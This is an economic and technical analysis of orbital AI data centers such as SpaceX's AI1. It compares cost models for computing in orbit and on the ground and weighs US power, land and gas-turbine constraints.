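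Faster lasers would speed up training in orbit. Van Berkel's figures use Starlink's 100 gigabits per second, and Google's Suncatcher aims for 100 times that. At that rate, his method suggests the cube of satellites could train models up to a quarter as fast as a data center on the ground, before allowing for the longer delays between satellites. Google has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a bench test. Its design would keep 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central one, but nobody has flown a formation of thousands that close together. Van Berkel considers even ten years optimistic for competitive training of the largest models in orbit.

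Inference avoids most of the problem because each request is independent. Van Berkel thinks aiming to run a trillion-parameter model within one satellite is reasonable, and the slow links between satellites would then hardly matter. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) similarly proposes a single long satellite whose computing modules connect through half-meter copper links. Forethought says a signal reaches the ground in only a few milliseconds.

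### What inference alone does to the market

Companies are already planning around inference. NVIDIA presents Kyber Galaxy as a machine for inference, and Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, reports that Starcloud raised the money for inference too. The inference market should keep growing, since every new user and AI agent adds to it. Some training could also move to orbit. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computing time goes into generating attempts at a task, which is essentially inference.

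Even so, SpaceX's goal of 100 GW a year is very large for this market. Van Berkel cites projections that the world will add well under 100 GW of capacity for inference in 2030, and well under 100 GW for training.

A fleet limited to inference may also have more idle time. Demand for inference rises and falls during the day, and a ground operator can use the quiet hours for training. SpaceX would need other work that fits on one satellite, such as the simulations and offline rendering that Turyshev suggests. Idle time is especially expensive in orbit because SpaceX pays almost the entire cost before a satellite does any work, while an idle ground data center saves on electricity. If a satellite's chips were busy 60% of the time instead of 80%, each hour of computing would cost a third more.

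## Is computing in orbit cheaper or dearer than on the ground?

Computing in orbit is more expensive today. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found estimates ranging from roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost of the same capacity on the ground. Forecasts for the 2030s differ more. In some, orbit becomes cheaper once launch costs about $100 per kilogram, while in others it always remains slightly more expensive. Analysts disagree about launch costs, and even more about the cost of building the satellite.

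### What it costs with today's technology

Nishball and colleagues published a detailed cost breakdown in June 2026, a few days before SpaceX showed AI1. They compare a small unit of 16 Nvidia B300 chips, drawing 30.5 kW, in orbit and on the ground. They give costs in dollars per chip per hour, the usual way to price rented AI chips.

| | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $2.00 | $1.81 |
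| Satellite and launch, or building | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Operations, including electricity | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total after allowing for failures | $10.91 | $2.49 |

The second row accounts for nearly all of the gap. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million, compared with $382,000 for the unit's share of a ground data center, and the satellite lasts five years instead of 15. The last row is based on the assumptions that radiation takes the orbital chips offline 5% of the time, and that an operator needs 20% spare chips in orbit but 5% on the ground. Under these assumptions, running a large language model would cost about $590 per billion tokens (the word fragments a model takes in and produces) in orbit, compared with $135 on the ground.

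A 30 kW unit is far too small to be economical, as Nishball and colleagues acknowledge, but larger projects don't look much better at today's prices. McCalip's online calculator compares the costs of computing in orbit and on the ground, using 15 adjustable inputs. Tom's Hardware reports the calculator's baseline costs as $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, a ratio of 3.2. The ground figure must leave out the chips, since they alone cost more than $20 billion per gigawatt in other models. If we add $25.6 billion for chips to each side, the ratio falls to about 1.8.

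Including chips also lowers the ratio of orbital to ground costs in The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026). Brendan Burke, the firm's research director, estimates that before chips, a data center costs $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, a ratio of 4.4. He expects Nvidia's next systems to approach $100 per watt. Adding that to both figures would bring the ratio down to 1.5, but orbit would still cost $58 billion more per gigawatt.

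The consultancy BCG includes chips in its estimate and covers 20 years instead of five. It puts the cost per megawatt at $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground, which makes orbit 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. Chips make up about half of the orbital total, or at least $330 million. That is more than BCG's entire estimate for the ground, so it must expect an orbital operator to buy far more chips than one on the ground. BCG assumes high failure rates and notes that one failure may force an operator to retire a whole satellite.

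### Two early studies of cheaper launch

For the European Space Policy Institute's *Data Centres in Space* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Munich modeled the cost of two ways to put about 1 GW of data center capacity in orbit. Ninety-six units of 10 MW each would cost about as much to build as a high-end ground data center, and possibly less to run, if launch costs fell considerably and the chips lasted at least three years. A constellation of 6,700 satellites of 150 kW each would cost twice as much to build as a ground site and more than three times as much to run.

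The second design closely resembles Starmind, since 150 kW was AI1's original peak power. That is a bad sign for SpaceX, but the comparison makes the large units look better than they are. At the 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt that Turyshev calculates, a 10 MW unit would weigh 340 to 590 tons, more than any rocket can lift, so it would need assembly in orbit, which ESPI itself describes as underdeveloped. SpaceX can build small satellites on a production line and launch them whole. Turyshev's estimates also suggest a smaller penalty for small satellites, because his cluster of 100 kW satellites weighs about the same per kilowatt as a single 1 MW satellite.

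Google's study from the same month is often cited for its break-even launch price of about $200 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that at this price, launching a satellite like Starlink's second version would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of solar power, spread over the satellite's life. That is comparable to the roughly $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt that US data centers pay for electricity.

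This comparison covers only launch and electricity, and they note that it isn't a full economic analysis. It leaves out the satellite and the building. Adding $2,600 a year for a satellite at Deutsche Bank's price brings the orbital total to about $3,400 a year. Adding $750 a year for a building that costs $15,000 per kilowatt and lasts 20 years brings the ground total to between $1,300 and $3,750. Launch at $200 would therefore make orbit competitive only where electricity is very expensive.

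Google projects that launch prices will reach $200 per kilogram around 2035, based on a learning curve. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Getting from Falcon Heavy's roughly $1,400 to $200 would take almost nine more doublings, which means increasing the total mass launched about 400-fold. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that this requires around 180 Starship launches a year, and that with 70% fewer launches the price would still fall to about $300. The curve describes what SpaceX charges, and its own cost could reach $200 much sooner.

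### The models side by side

The table adds Forethought's model, which the next part works through. Ratios above 1 mean that orbit costs more.

| Model | Date | What it compares | Orbit ÷ ground | Break-even launch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPI | Nov. 2025 | 1 GW in small satellites | 2 for capital, over 3 for operations | not given |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Nov. 2025 | Launch against ground electricity | 0.3–1.4 at $200/kg | about $200/kg |
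| McCalip's calculator | not given | Baseline, apparently without chips | 3.2 | depends on inputs |
| Forethought | May 2026 | 1 GW for five years, with chips | 0.7–1.3 at $50–250/kg | about $100/kg |
| Nishball and colleagues | June 2026 | 30.5 kW today, with chips | 4.4 | not given; parity around 2040 |
| The Futurum Group | July 2026 | Cost per watt, without chips | 4.4 | not given |
| BCG | 2026 | 20 years, with chips | 2.5–3 | none; 1.1 at best |

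The highest ratios are based on today's launch prices and satellites, while Forethought assumes a future in which Starship works, so these numbers don't really conflict.

Nishball and colleagues expect orbit to be about 30% more expensive than the ground by the early 2030s and to cost the same around 2040. In a second scenario, named after Musk, new ground capacity becomes scarce and expensive, and the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s. The team describes both as upside cases. BCG expects orbit to cost about 1.5 times as much as the ground in a decade, if launch costs fall by two-thirds, satellite weight halves and the failure rate drops to 10%. With full Starship economics and a 5% failure rate, it still finds orbit 10% more expensive. Bain & Company, another consultancy, thinks orbital data centers could begin scaling in the early 2030s.

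### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought's estimates are the most favorable to orbit, and it states enough of its assumptions for readers to check the estimates. It calculates the cost of 1 GW of computing over five years in three ground scenarios and three orbital ones. Each scenario includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware.

| | Five-year total | Without chips | Chips' share |
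|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion | 68% |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion | 60% |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion | 70% |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion | 53% |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion | 73% |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 84% |

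At a launch cost of $250 per kilogram, computing in orbit is more expensive than any of the ground options. At $100 it costs 5% less than the cheapest ground option, and at $50 it costs 18% less.

Forethought's orbital scenarios differ in hardware as well as launch cost. Forethought assumes that the servers weigh 17% less than on the ground in the $100 scenario and 54% less in the $50 one, and that the radiators run hotter. We can separate the effect of launch cost from that of satellite mass by using the masses inferred earlier from Forethought's radiator figures, about 44 kg per kilowatt for the $250 scenario and 35 kg for the $100 one. If SpaceX launched the heavier satellite at $100 per kilogram, the total would be about $39 billion, more than the cost of a grid-connected site. The heavier satellite breaks even at a launch cost of roughly $60 to $155 per kilogram, depending on which ground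 site it competes with, and the lighter one at roughly $135 to $255.

"About $100 per kilogram" is a fair summary of Forethought's result only if the satellite is also somewhat better than Forethought's conservative design.

### Why identical chips limit the savings

Orbit can't save money on chips that cost the same everywhere. Suppose that SpaceX could build, launch and run its satellites for nothing. One gigawatt would still cost $25.6 billion, so the most it could save compared with Forethought's ground sites is:

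- 30% compared with solar and gas, or $11.2 billion
- 32% compared with the grid, or $12.0 billion
- 40% compared with full battery backup, or $16.9 billion

Nishball and colleagues' figures imply a smaller maximum saving. Chips account for $1.81 of the $2.37 hourly cost on the ground, which leaves at most 24% to save.

The maximum percentage saving from orbit falls as chips get more expensive. Huang has said that a new site costs nearly $100 billion per gigawatt, about half of it for computing. With chips at $50 billion per gigawatt and Forethought's figures for the other costs, a free satellite would save only 18% to 25%.

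The chips make orbit's saving smaller than talk of free solar power suggests. In Forethought's best scenario, orbit cuts the cost of everything except the chips by 58% compared with solar and gas, but the whole bill by only 18%. That is still a worthwhile saving of $6.5 billion per gigawatt, but small problems with the chips can use it up. Turyshev points out that a satellite's chips are fixed when it is built and then wait for testing, launch and commissioning. If chips lose 20% of their value a year, as in his example, a wait six months longer than on the ground would cost about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, more than the $1.8 billion advantage orbit has at a launch price of $100 per kilogram.

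SpaceX could get around the ceiling if chips for orbit were cheaper than chips for the ground. Nishball and colleagues expect satellites to end up using smaller, specialized chips, like the ones Tesla designs for its cars. But a cheaper chip would usually lower costs on the ground too, so it would favor orbit only if ground data centers couldn't use it or had to pay a supplier's margin that SpaceX avoided.

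The ceiling applies to cost alone, not to the value of getting computing sooner.

### The break-even for energy is a different number

Forethought also gives break-even launch costs of $250 and $50 per kilogram, which compare only the cost of power. People easily confuse these with the break-even of $100 per kilogram for a whole data center.

The $250 figure comes from comparing solar power in orbit with an off-grid plant on the ground. Forethought estimates that supplying 1 kW around the clock for five years takes 17.6 kg of Starlink-type panels in orbit, which cost about $1,200 to make. On the ground, it takes $5,590 of equipment and fuel, mainly $2,975 of solar panels and $1,500 of batteries, with a gas turbine as backup. Orbital power is therefore cheaper only if launching the panels costs less than about $4,390, or about $250 per kg.

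The result changes a great deal with the ground plant and the type of panel:

| Power source on the ground | Break-even, Starlink-type panels | Break-even, lightweight panels |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid solar, batteries and gas | $250/kg | about $570/kg |
| Off-grid solar and batteries only | about $1,090/kg | about $2,320/kg |
| The same, with very cheap batteries | $519/kg | $1,133/kg |

A solar plant without gas needs enough batteries to get through several cloudy days, and at Forethought's price those batteries cost $14,000 per kilowatt. Computing in orbit could therefore be cheaper than running on such a plant, even at close to today's launch costs. But few companies would choose one if they could get a gas turbine.

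The $50 figure comes from comparing orbit with the cheapest power sources on Earth by levelized cost of energy. At that launch cost, Forethought puts orbital solar at $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any current source on the ground. The cheaper ground sources make this a harder test for orbit, but the levelized cost of a solar farm leaves out the batteries or backup needed to run a data center at night, which makes the test easier.

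A more serious weakness of the $250 figure is that Forethought charges the entire ground plant to the satellite's five-year life, although solar panels and turbines last much longer. If the plant ran for 20 years with one new set of batteries, its cost per five years would fall from $5,590 to about $1,900, and the break-even launch cost with Starlink-type panels would drop to around $40 per kilogram. Including an 8% cost of capital, which counts against long-lived equipment, would raise the break-even cost to around $80. The $250 figure is still reasonable for a company that needs off-grid power only until its grid connection arrives, but it is much too high for a permanent site.

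Forethought's model of the whole data center avoids this problem by spreading ground construction over 20 years, so its whole-system break-even of $100 is the better number to use. That figure also accounts for launching the rest of the satellite, which weighs about as much as the panels, and for the extra satellites needed to make up for failed chips.

### Why the models disagree

The table starts from Forethought's $100 scenario and its grid-connected site, a comparison in which orbit is $2.6 billion cheaper. It then changes one assumption at a time to show how much each matters.

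| Change | Effect per GW over five years |
|---|---|
| The satellite costs $13,000 per kW to build instead of about $3,300 | $13.4 billion worse for orbit |
| A $12,500 per kW ground site lasts 5 years instead of 20 | $9.4 billion better for orbit |
| Launch costs $250/kg instead of $100/kg | $7.2 billion worse for orbit |
| Ground electricity costs twice as much | $4.1 billion better for orbit |
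| Orbit needs 20% spare chips and the ground 5% | $3.8 billion worse for orbit |
| Investors want a 15% return on orbital chips instead of 10.3% | $2.9 billion worse for orbit |
| The satellite weighs 18 kg per kW instead of 35 | $2.3 billion better for orbit |

Any of the changes that hurt orbit would wipe out its lead.

The cost of building the satellite matters most, and the models differ most on it. Forethought's $100 scenario leaves $3,300 per kilowatt for the satellite after subtracting the chips, the launch and an allowance for failures. Deutsche Bank expects $13,000 per kilowatt for AI1 in 2029. Nishball and colleagues' unit costs about $49,000 per kilowatt today, without its chips or launch. At Forethought's price, an AI1 averaging 120 kW would cost around $400,000, with a quarter to a third of that going to solar panels. That seems very cheap for a large spacecraft with thrusters,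 lasers, pumps and a radiator the size of a small apartment. This is the weakest part of Forethought's case, although SpaceX may well build satellites for less than anyone else.

Mass matters less in the table than in earlier comparisons because launch is already cheap at $100 per kilogram. At $250, the lighter satellite would save $5.9 billion instead of $2.3 billion. *Crunching the numbers*, an article about McCalip's calculator, also treats power per kilogram and satellite cost per watt as no less crucial than launch price.

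The assumed lifespan of a ground data center is more of an accounting choice than a fact about technology, but it can decide whether orbit or ground is cheaper. Deutsche Bank spreads the cost of a building over its first five years and finds that satellites are cheaper by 2032. Forethought uses 20 years, and Nishball and colleagues use 15. The longer lifespans are more realistic, although a building designed for today's chips may need expensive new cooling and power equipment to house the next ones.

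Electricity matters less than SpaceX's emphasis on sunlight might suggest. Nishball and colleagues assume a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and all operating costs together make up only 9% of the ground site's total cost. Doubling that electricity price would raise Forethought's break-even launch cost by about $85 per kilogram. This would help SpaceX a lot if launch costs were close to the break-even level, but not at today's costs.

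The same chips also cost more to finance in orbit than on the ground, because investors see orbit as riskier. Nishball and colleagues assume a 15% cost of capital for orbit, falling to the ground rate of 10.3% within about ten years. SpaceX might avoid the higher rate by raising money as a whole company instead of borrowing against one satellite fleet, but its shareholders would still bear the risk.

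If chips cost the same in orbit and on the ground, including them changes the ratio of the two total costs but not the dollar difference. A claim that orbit costs "three times as much" therefore means little unless readers know whether it includes chips.

### What if launch were free?

With today's satellites, computing in orbit would cost more than on the ground even if launch were free. In Nishball and colleagues' estimate, launching each unit costs $1.6 million and the satellite itself costs $1.5 million, which is four times the cost of the equivalent share of a ground data center. Without the launch cost, orbital computing would still cost about $5.40 per chip-hour, or 2.3 times as much as on the ground, before allowing for failures. Launch is about a fifth of the orbital total in BCG's figures, so free launch would reduce the cost of orbital computing from 2.5–3 times the ground cost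 to roughly 2–2.4 times.

AI1 would be much cheaper, but it might still cost more than computing on the ground. Putting Deutsche Bank's $13,000 satellite into Forethought's model with free launch gives a total of $43.5 billion per gigawatt, slightly more than the most expensive ground site, which has full battery backup. Reducing the allowance for failed chips from 38% to 25%, which is closer to the computing actually lost, lowers the total to about $41.9 billion. That is cheaper than the site with full battery backup but more expensive than the other two.

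SpaceX has to bring down the cost of both satellites and launch. Even if launch were free, the satellite could cost at most $8,100 to $12,200 per kilowatt with Forethought's allowance for failures. If the satellite were free and weighed 35 kg per kilowatt, launch could cost at most about $230 to $350 per kilogram.

Cheaper launches may also make satellites cheaper. Satellite builders spend a lot of money to save weight because launch is so expensive. If launch were nearly free, SpaceX could use heavier radiators, thicker shielding and ordinary industrial parts, and the satellite would cost less even though it weighed more. Applying Turyshev's rule with a constant build cost per kilogram would leave out this saving. The saving is limited, though, because every extra kilogram uses capacity on a rocket that can fly only so often.

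### What AI1's figures imply

SpaceX published AI1's specifications after most of these models appeared. Deutsche Bank used SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton in July. BCG cites AI1's 110-square-meter radiators as a sign that cooling may be improving faster than expected, but still says a 100 kW satellite needs about 400 square meters. BCG estimates that launching 1 GW today would cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies a satellite mass of 20 kg per kilowatt, close to AI1's likely 18. BCG's finding that orbit remains more expensive therefore doesn't come from assuming an unusually heavy satellite.

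A rough estimate for AI1 around 2029 is based on a satellite that, for each kilowatt, weighs 18 kg and costs $13,000 to build. It also assumes that launch costs $200 per kilogram and that SpaceX launches 25% extra to make up for failed chips. With Forethought's chips, 1 GW would then cost about $46 billion over five years, 9% to 26% more than Forethought's ground sites. Deutsche Bank's estimate works out to about 10% more once chips are included, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because the satellite cost used here comes from the bank.

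To match the cost of computing on the ground at that launch cost, SpaceX would have to build AI1 for about $5,400 to $9,900 per kilowatt. For the original 120 kW design, that is roughly $640,000 to $1.2 million per satellite, excluding chips, while Deutsche Bank expects nearly $1.6 million. Cutting the launch cost from $200 to $100 per kilogram would let SpaceX spend only about $220,000 more on building each satellite.

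## Does orbit escape the limits of power and land on Earth?

If AI1 costs 9% to 26% more than a ground site in 2029, customers will need a reason other than cost to choose it. SpaceX calls satellites the fastest way to add computing and says on its website that they avoid "Earth's grid, land, and cooling constraints".

Orbital data centers avoid the wait for a grid connection and disputes with neighbors. But most of the limits on the ground are delays or higher prices, and data center companies are already paying to get around them. An earlier start is worth thousands of dollars per kilowatt, which would justify AI1's extra cost if satellites could begin operating a year or two sooner than data centers on the ground, but they probably couldn't for a company choosing today.

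### The case for leaving the ground

US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the national total. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that this would reach 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the total, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The US generated about 4,400 TWh in 2025, so even if the total didn't grow, 11.8% would be about 520 TWh, equivalent to a constant load of 59 GW.

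The new central estimate is near the top of the old range but is for a date two years later, so it doesn't show that demand is growing faster than the lab expected. That is still a lot of growth for a power system where demand has grown little in decades. Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that data centers will account for more than 40% of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years.

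Connecting to the grid takes five to seven years in the US, according to Nishball and colleagues, and roughly seven in practice on PJM, the country's largest grid, which serves the data centers of northern Virginia. Power plants have to wait too. Their median wait was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Grid operators have to study how each new connection would change the flow of power and what upgrades it would need, and they have a large backlog of these studies.

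The grids' spare capacity is also shrinking. Nishball and colleagues estimate that the US regional grids had 70 GW of reliable capacity beyond what they needed for peak demand and reserves in 2021, and 18 GW in 2025. They expect a shortfall from 2027, reaching about 40 GW in 2030.

A company that gives up on the grid and orders a large gas turbine will probably wait about five years. The three biggest makers are all in a similar position:

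- **GE Vernova** had a backlog of 116 GW at the end of June and was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. By November it expected at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, at an average price per kilowatt nearly 50% higher than in 2025 (ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026)).
- **Siemens Energy** had sold out by April and was filling orders for 2030 and 2031. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that it received more orders in 18 months than in the previous two decades.
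- **Mitsubishi Power** also has a full order book through 2030, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

Local opposition also makes data centers on land harder to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists it with grid capacity and permitting rules as a tightening constraint in the US. Some places have paused approvals, and according to a Heatmap headline listed by the newsletter Faster, Please!, opponents of these moratoria are challenging them in court as unconstitutional. SpaceX's AI business faces a possible $6.1 million fine over a data center in Mississippi and a new court case over gas turbines, according to a headline on ServerNews.

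Forethought estimates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and a satellite can use that energy without a grid connection.

### Is the US running out of power or land?

People often use "limit" to describe three different problems. If there isn't enough sunlight or land at any price, orbit may be the only way to grow. If the power exists but takes years to connect, orbit helps only if it is faster. If a company can have power now by paying more, orbit has to cost less than the alternative.

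Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is not a binding constraint on AI in the US. It says US power supply has barely grown in 40 years because demand was flat, not because the country can't build, as people often conclude. After inflation, electricity prices have hardly changed in 20 years, and a shortage would have pushed them up.

Epoch AI then assumes that AI will need 100 GW in the US by 2030, above its own range of 30 to 80 GW, and counts what could supply it.

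| Source | Potential through 2030 | How much of it AI could use |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens | over 200 GW worldwide | Unknown; many go to other countries and other customers |
| New US solar | 200 GW | About 40 GW after allowing for night and weather |
| Demand response | 76–126 GW | Perhaps less, since nobody has tried it on this scale |

Demand response means using less power when the grid is busiest. Grids are built to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days a year and have plenty of spare capacity the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a study which found that if new data centers cut their annual power use by 0.25%, spread across about 85 hours, the existing system could supply another 76 GW. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University study, probably the same one, for a figure of roughly 100 GW without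 new power plants or lines.

This is compatible with the shortfall that Nishball and colleagues expect, because they measure what the grid can reliably supply at its peak, while demand response uses capacity that sits idle at other times.

Chips cost about ten times as much as power in the newest data centers, so a company that can afford the chips can afford expensive electricity. If the price of power tripled, the combined cost of chips and power would rise by only about 18%. Epoch AI concludes that power problems will likely add months, not years, to construction.

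Gas is the weakest part of this argument, and it has become weaker since December 2025. GE Vernova's backlog then ran into 2028, and the company said that only a small portion of it was for data centers. Data center operators now make up a fifth of its gas equipment customers, and a new buyer has to wait until 2031. The factories will still deliver many turbines before then, but mostly to companies that have already ordered them, so a new buyer who wants one sooner would have to buy another customer's delivery slot.

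In June 2026 Nishball and colleagues found that the industry had gone from being short of power to being short of chips. They estimate that data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, with chip factories unable to keep up. Moving data centers to orbit can't relieve a chip shortage, because satellites need the same chips. An earlier CSIS paper, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing, but it assumes this as a premise.

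Epoch AI is therefore probably right about the US as a whole up to 2030. But "months, but not years" is too optimistic for any company that insists on a grid connection in Virginia or a large new turbine.

### When would land run out?

One gigawatt of solar panels takes up about 30 square kilometers, according to Epoch AI, and the US has about 1.5 million square kilometers of land with strong sunlight. If panels deliver a fifth of their rated power on average, a data center that draws 1 GW around the clock needs 5 GW of panels, or 150 square kilometers. Supplying Starmind's full 120 GW from solar panels on the ground would take 18,000 square kilometers, a little over 1% of that sunny land.

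Land would become a physical limit at a much larger scale. Musk has described Terafab as a factory that would produce a terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing a year, most of it for space. Powering one terawatt with solar panels on the ground would take about 150,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of the state of Georgia, and SpaceX would need that much additional land every year. The argument that AI will outgrow the Earth is reasonable at that scale, but it has little bearing on the satellites SpaceX wants to launch in 2028.

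Land is also a small part of a data center's cost. Nishball and colleagues list the largest costs of a ground site, apart from chips, as the building, cooling, transformers and grid connection, and physical security. Suppose a 1 GW campus needs roughly 1,000 acres. At $100,000 an acre, the land would cost $100 million, or 0.3% of the $37.6 billion that Forethought estimates for a grid-connected site over five years. At $1 million an acre, it would be just under 3%, and the owner could sell the land afterward. A solar-powered site would need far more land, 150 square kilometers or about 37,000 acres, but desert land at $10,000 an acre would bring the cost to $370 million, about 1% of the $37.6 billion.

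Companies pay a lot for land with power and permission to build, and satellites do avoid that cost. Some developers now secure the grid connection and then sell the site. Nishball and colleagues report that Oracle committed at least $3.65 billion to support 1.4 GW at a campus in Michigan, or about $2,600 per kilowatt.

### What it costs to skip the queue

Many companies have stopped waiting for the grid. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites the firm Cleanview's finding that a third of planned US data centers would make their own power, mostly from gas. Nishball and colleagues expect on-site power to supply half of new AI capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025.

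They mostly avoid the five-year wait by buying smaller turbines. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive in April that a small turbine takes 18 to 36 months to arrive. Large turbines need enormous forged parts that only a few factories can make. Last year, 70% of the gas turbines ordered were under 100 MW. Small turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and Epoch AI found some that cost over 50% more than large, efficient ones.

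Converting old bitcoin mines is another way to avoid the queue, because they already have grid connections and substations. Nishball and colleagues count about 2 GW of contracted conversions by the end of 2026 and 5 GW by the end of 2027, at a cost similar to or lower than that of a new grid-connected site. This capacity is available quickly, but the supply is small, and Nishball and colleagues expect it to run out in a few years.

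The third option is an off-grid site powered by solar panels, batteries and some gas. A report quoted by Epoch AI estimates that one could be running in around two years, although the report's ranges for getting the site and building on it add up to two to four years. Epoch knew of no gigawatt-scale data center planned to run mainly on solar.

On-site power costs about $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, according to Nishball and colleagues. Grid power can already cost around $150 in major US markets, but their cost model uses $87, which makes on-site power look more expensive by comparison. The difference of $23 to $83 adds about $200 to $730 a year for each kilowatt running constantly. A kilowatt of AI computing earns about $12,500 a year, so the extra cost of going off-grid is 2% to 6% of revenue.

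Rising turbine prices add little to the total cost of a gas-powered data center. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price, and says they make up 20% to 30% of the cost of an efficient gas plant. That implies a plant costs $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, while the chips it powers cost more than $25,000 per kilowatt. Forethought similarly estimates that an off-grid site would cost between slightly less and 13% more than a grid-connected one.

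So there are ways to get power on Earth within about three years at a modest premium, but they have limits. Gas turbines need air-pollution permits, and every kind of site needs transformers, which depend on a special steel that few companies make. If AI demand grew by hundreds of gigawatts a year, Nishball and colleagues expect the cost of a new site to rise beyond $20,000 per kilowatt. They say the size of that increase will determine whether orbit makes sense. The increase might have to be large, because if a site lasts 20 years, each additional $10,000 per kilowatt adds only $2,500 per kilowatt to the five-year cost, before interest.

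### What is an earlier start worth?

Nishball and colleagues report that large AI contracts bring in $12 million to $13 million a year per megawatt, or about $12,500 per kilowatt. Forethought's grid-connected site, including the chips, costs $37,600 per kilowatt over five years, or about $7,500 a year. That leaves a profit of about $5,000 per kilowatt a year.

Opening a year earlier gives the owner one more year of that profit, so the owner could pay up to $5,000 more per kilowatt to open one year earlier and up to $10,000 more to open two years earlier. This agrees with a separate estimate by Nishball and colleagues, who value getting 200 MW online six months early at $400 million to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt.

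The value of speed depends heavily on what computing earns:

| Revenue per kW a year | Worth of starting one year earlier | Worth of starting two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | about nothing | about nothing |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $12,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $15,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |

A 20% fall in revenue would halve the value of an early start, so a company that pays extra for speed is betting that computing will stay scarce. But a company with nowhere to plug in its chips has already paid for them, so it loses nearly all of the $12,500 a year, far more than $5,000.

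The rough estimate for AI1 in 2029 was $46,000 per kilowatt, which is $3,500 to $9,200 more than Forethought's three ground sites. A one-year head start, worth $5,000 per kilowatt, would cover the difference only for the most expensive site, which is off-grid with full battery backup. A two-year head start would cover it for all three, though only just for the cheapest. The owner gets this benefit once but pays the extra cost every five years, with each new generation of satellites, unless they become cheaper.

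No head start could justify putting a data center in orbit at today's costs. For the small unit that Nishball and colleagues priced, computing in orbit costs about $29,000 more per kilowatt per year than on the ground, and that extra cost is more than twice what the computing earns.

### Would orbit actually be faster?

Any head start from orbit matters only relative to the fastest alternative. Few companies that care about speed would wait seven years for grid power, the comparison that makes SpaceX's argument most persuasive. The table shows roughly when a company ordering in December 2026 could get each kind of power.

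| Option | Wait | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid solar, batteries and gas | 2 to 4 years | end of 2028 to end of 2030 |
| Small gas turbines | 18 to 36 months for delivery | mid-2028 to end of 2029 |
| Large gas turbine | about 5 years for delivery | end of 2031 |
| PJM grid connection | about 7 years | end of 2033 |
| Orbit, SpaceX's target | about 1 year | thousands of satellites from late 2027 |
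| Orbit, Forethought's estimate | 3 to 5 years from May 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |

Forethought estimates that orbit would be ready at about the same time as small turbines or a little later. SpaceX's own target would make orbit the fastest of these options, but it is less believable. It would require a satellite that has never flown to enter mass production within about a year, and a rocket that has never reused its upper stage to launch it in quantity. In Forethought's slow scenario, the first substantial batch launches during 2031 and totals about 4 GW, while forecasters expect perhaps 100 GW of data centers on the ground by 2030.

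Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns, is also good evidence that data centers can be built quickly on Earth. Epoch AI describes how xAI caught up with older rivals by renting gas power before it had a grid connection and running turbines before it had permits. It also took apart a gas plant overseas and imported it. SpaceX expects to have more than 2 GW of computing on the ground by the end of this year, before it has any in orbit.

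Orbit could have a more lasting speed advantage in the 2030s. Each ground site needs its own land, permits and power, and the easiest sites are used first. Satellites are identical, and one licence covers all of them. The FCC approved up to a million satellites in about ten months, much less time than many single sites wait for a grid connection. If SpaceX had a working production line and rockets to spare, it could add each gigawatt without starting over. By then, though, the turbine makers will have expanded too. Epoch AI reports that Siemens plans to raise its turbine production from 17 GW a year in 2024 to over 30 GW a year by 2028.

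### The limits that orbit adds

Orbital data centers don't need a grid connection, but SpaceX can add them only as fast as Starship can fly and its new Texas factory can build satellites. A ground developer who can't get a turbine from GE Vernova can try Siemens, solar panels or a site that already has power, such as a bitcoin mine. But an orbital developer has only one realistic launch provider, SpaceX, and Forethought finds that its competitors are several years behind.

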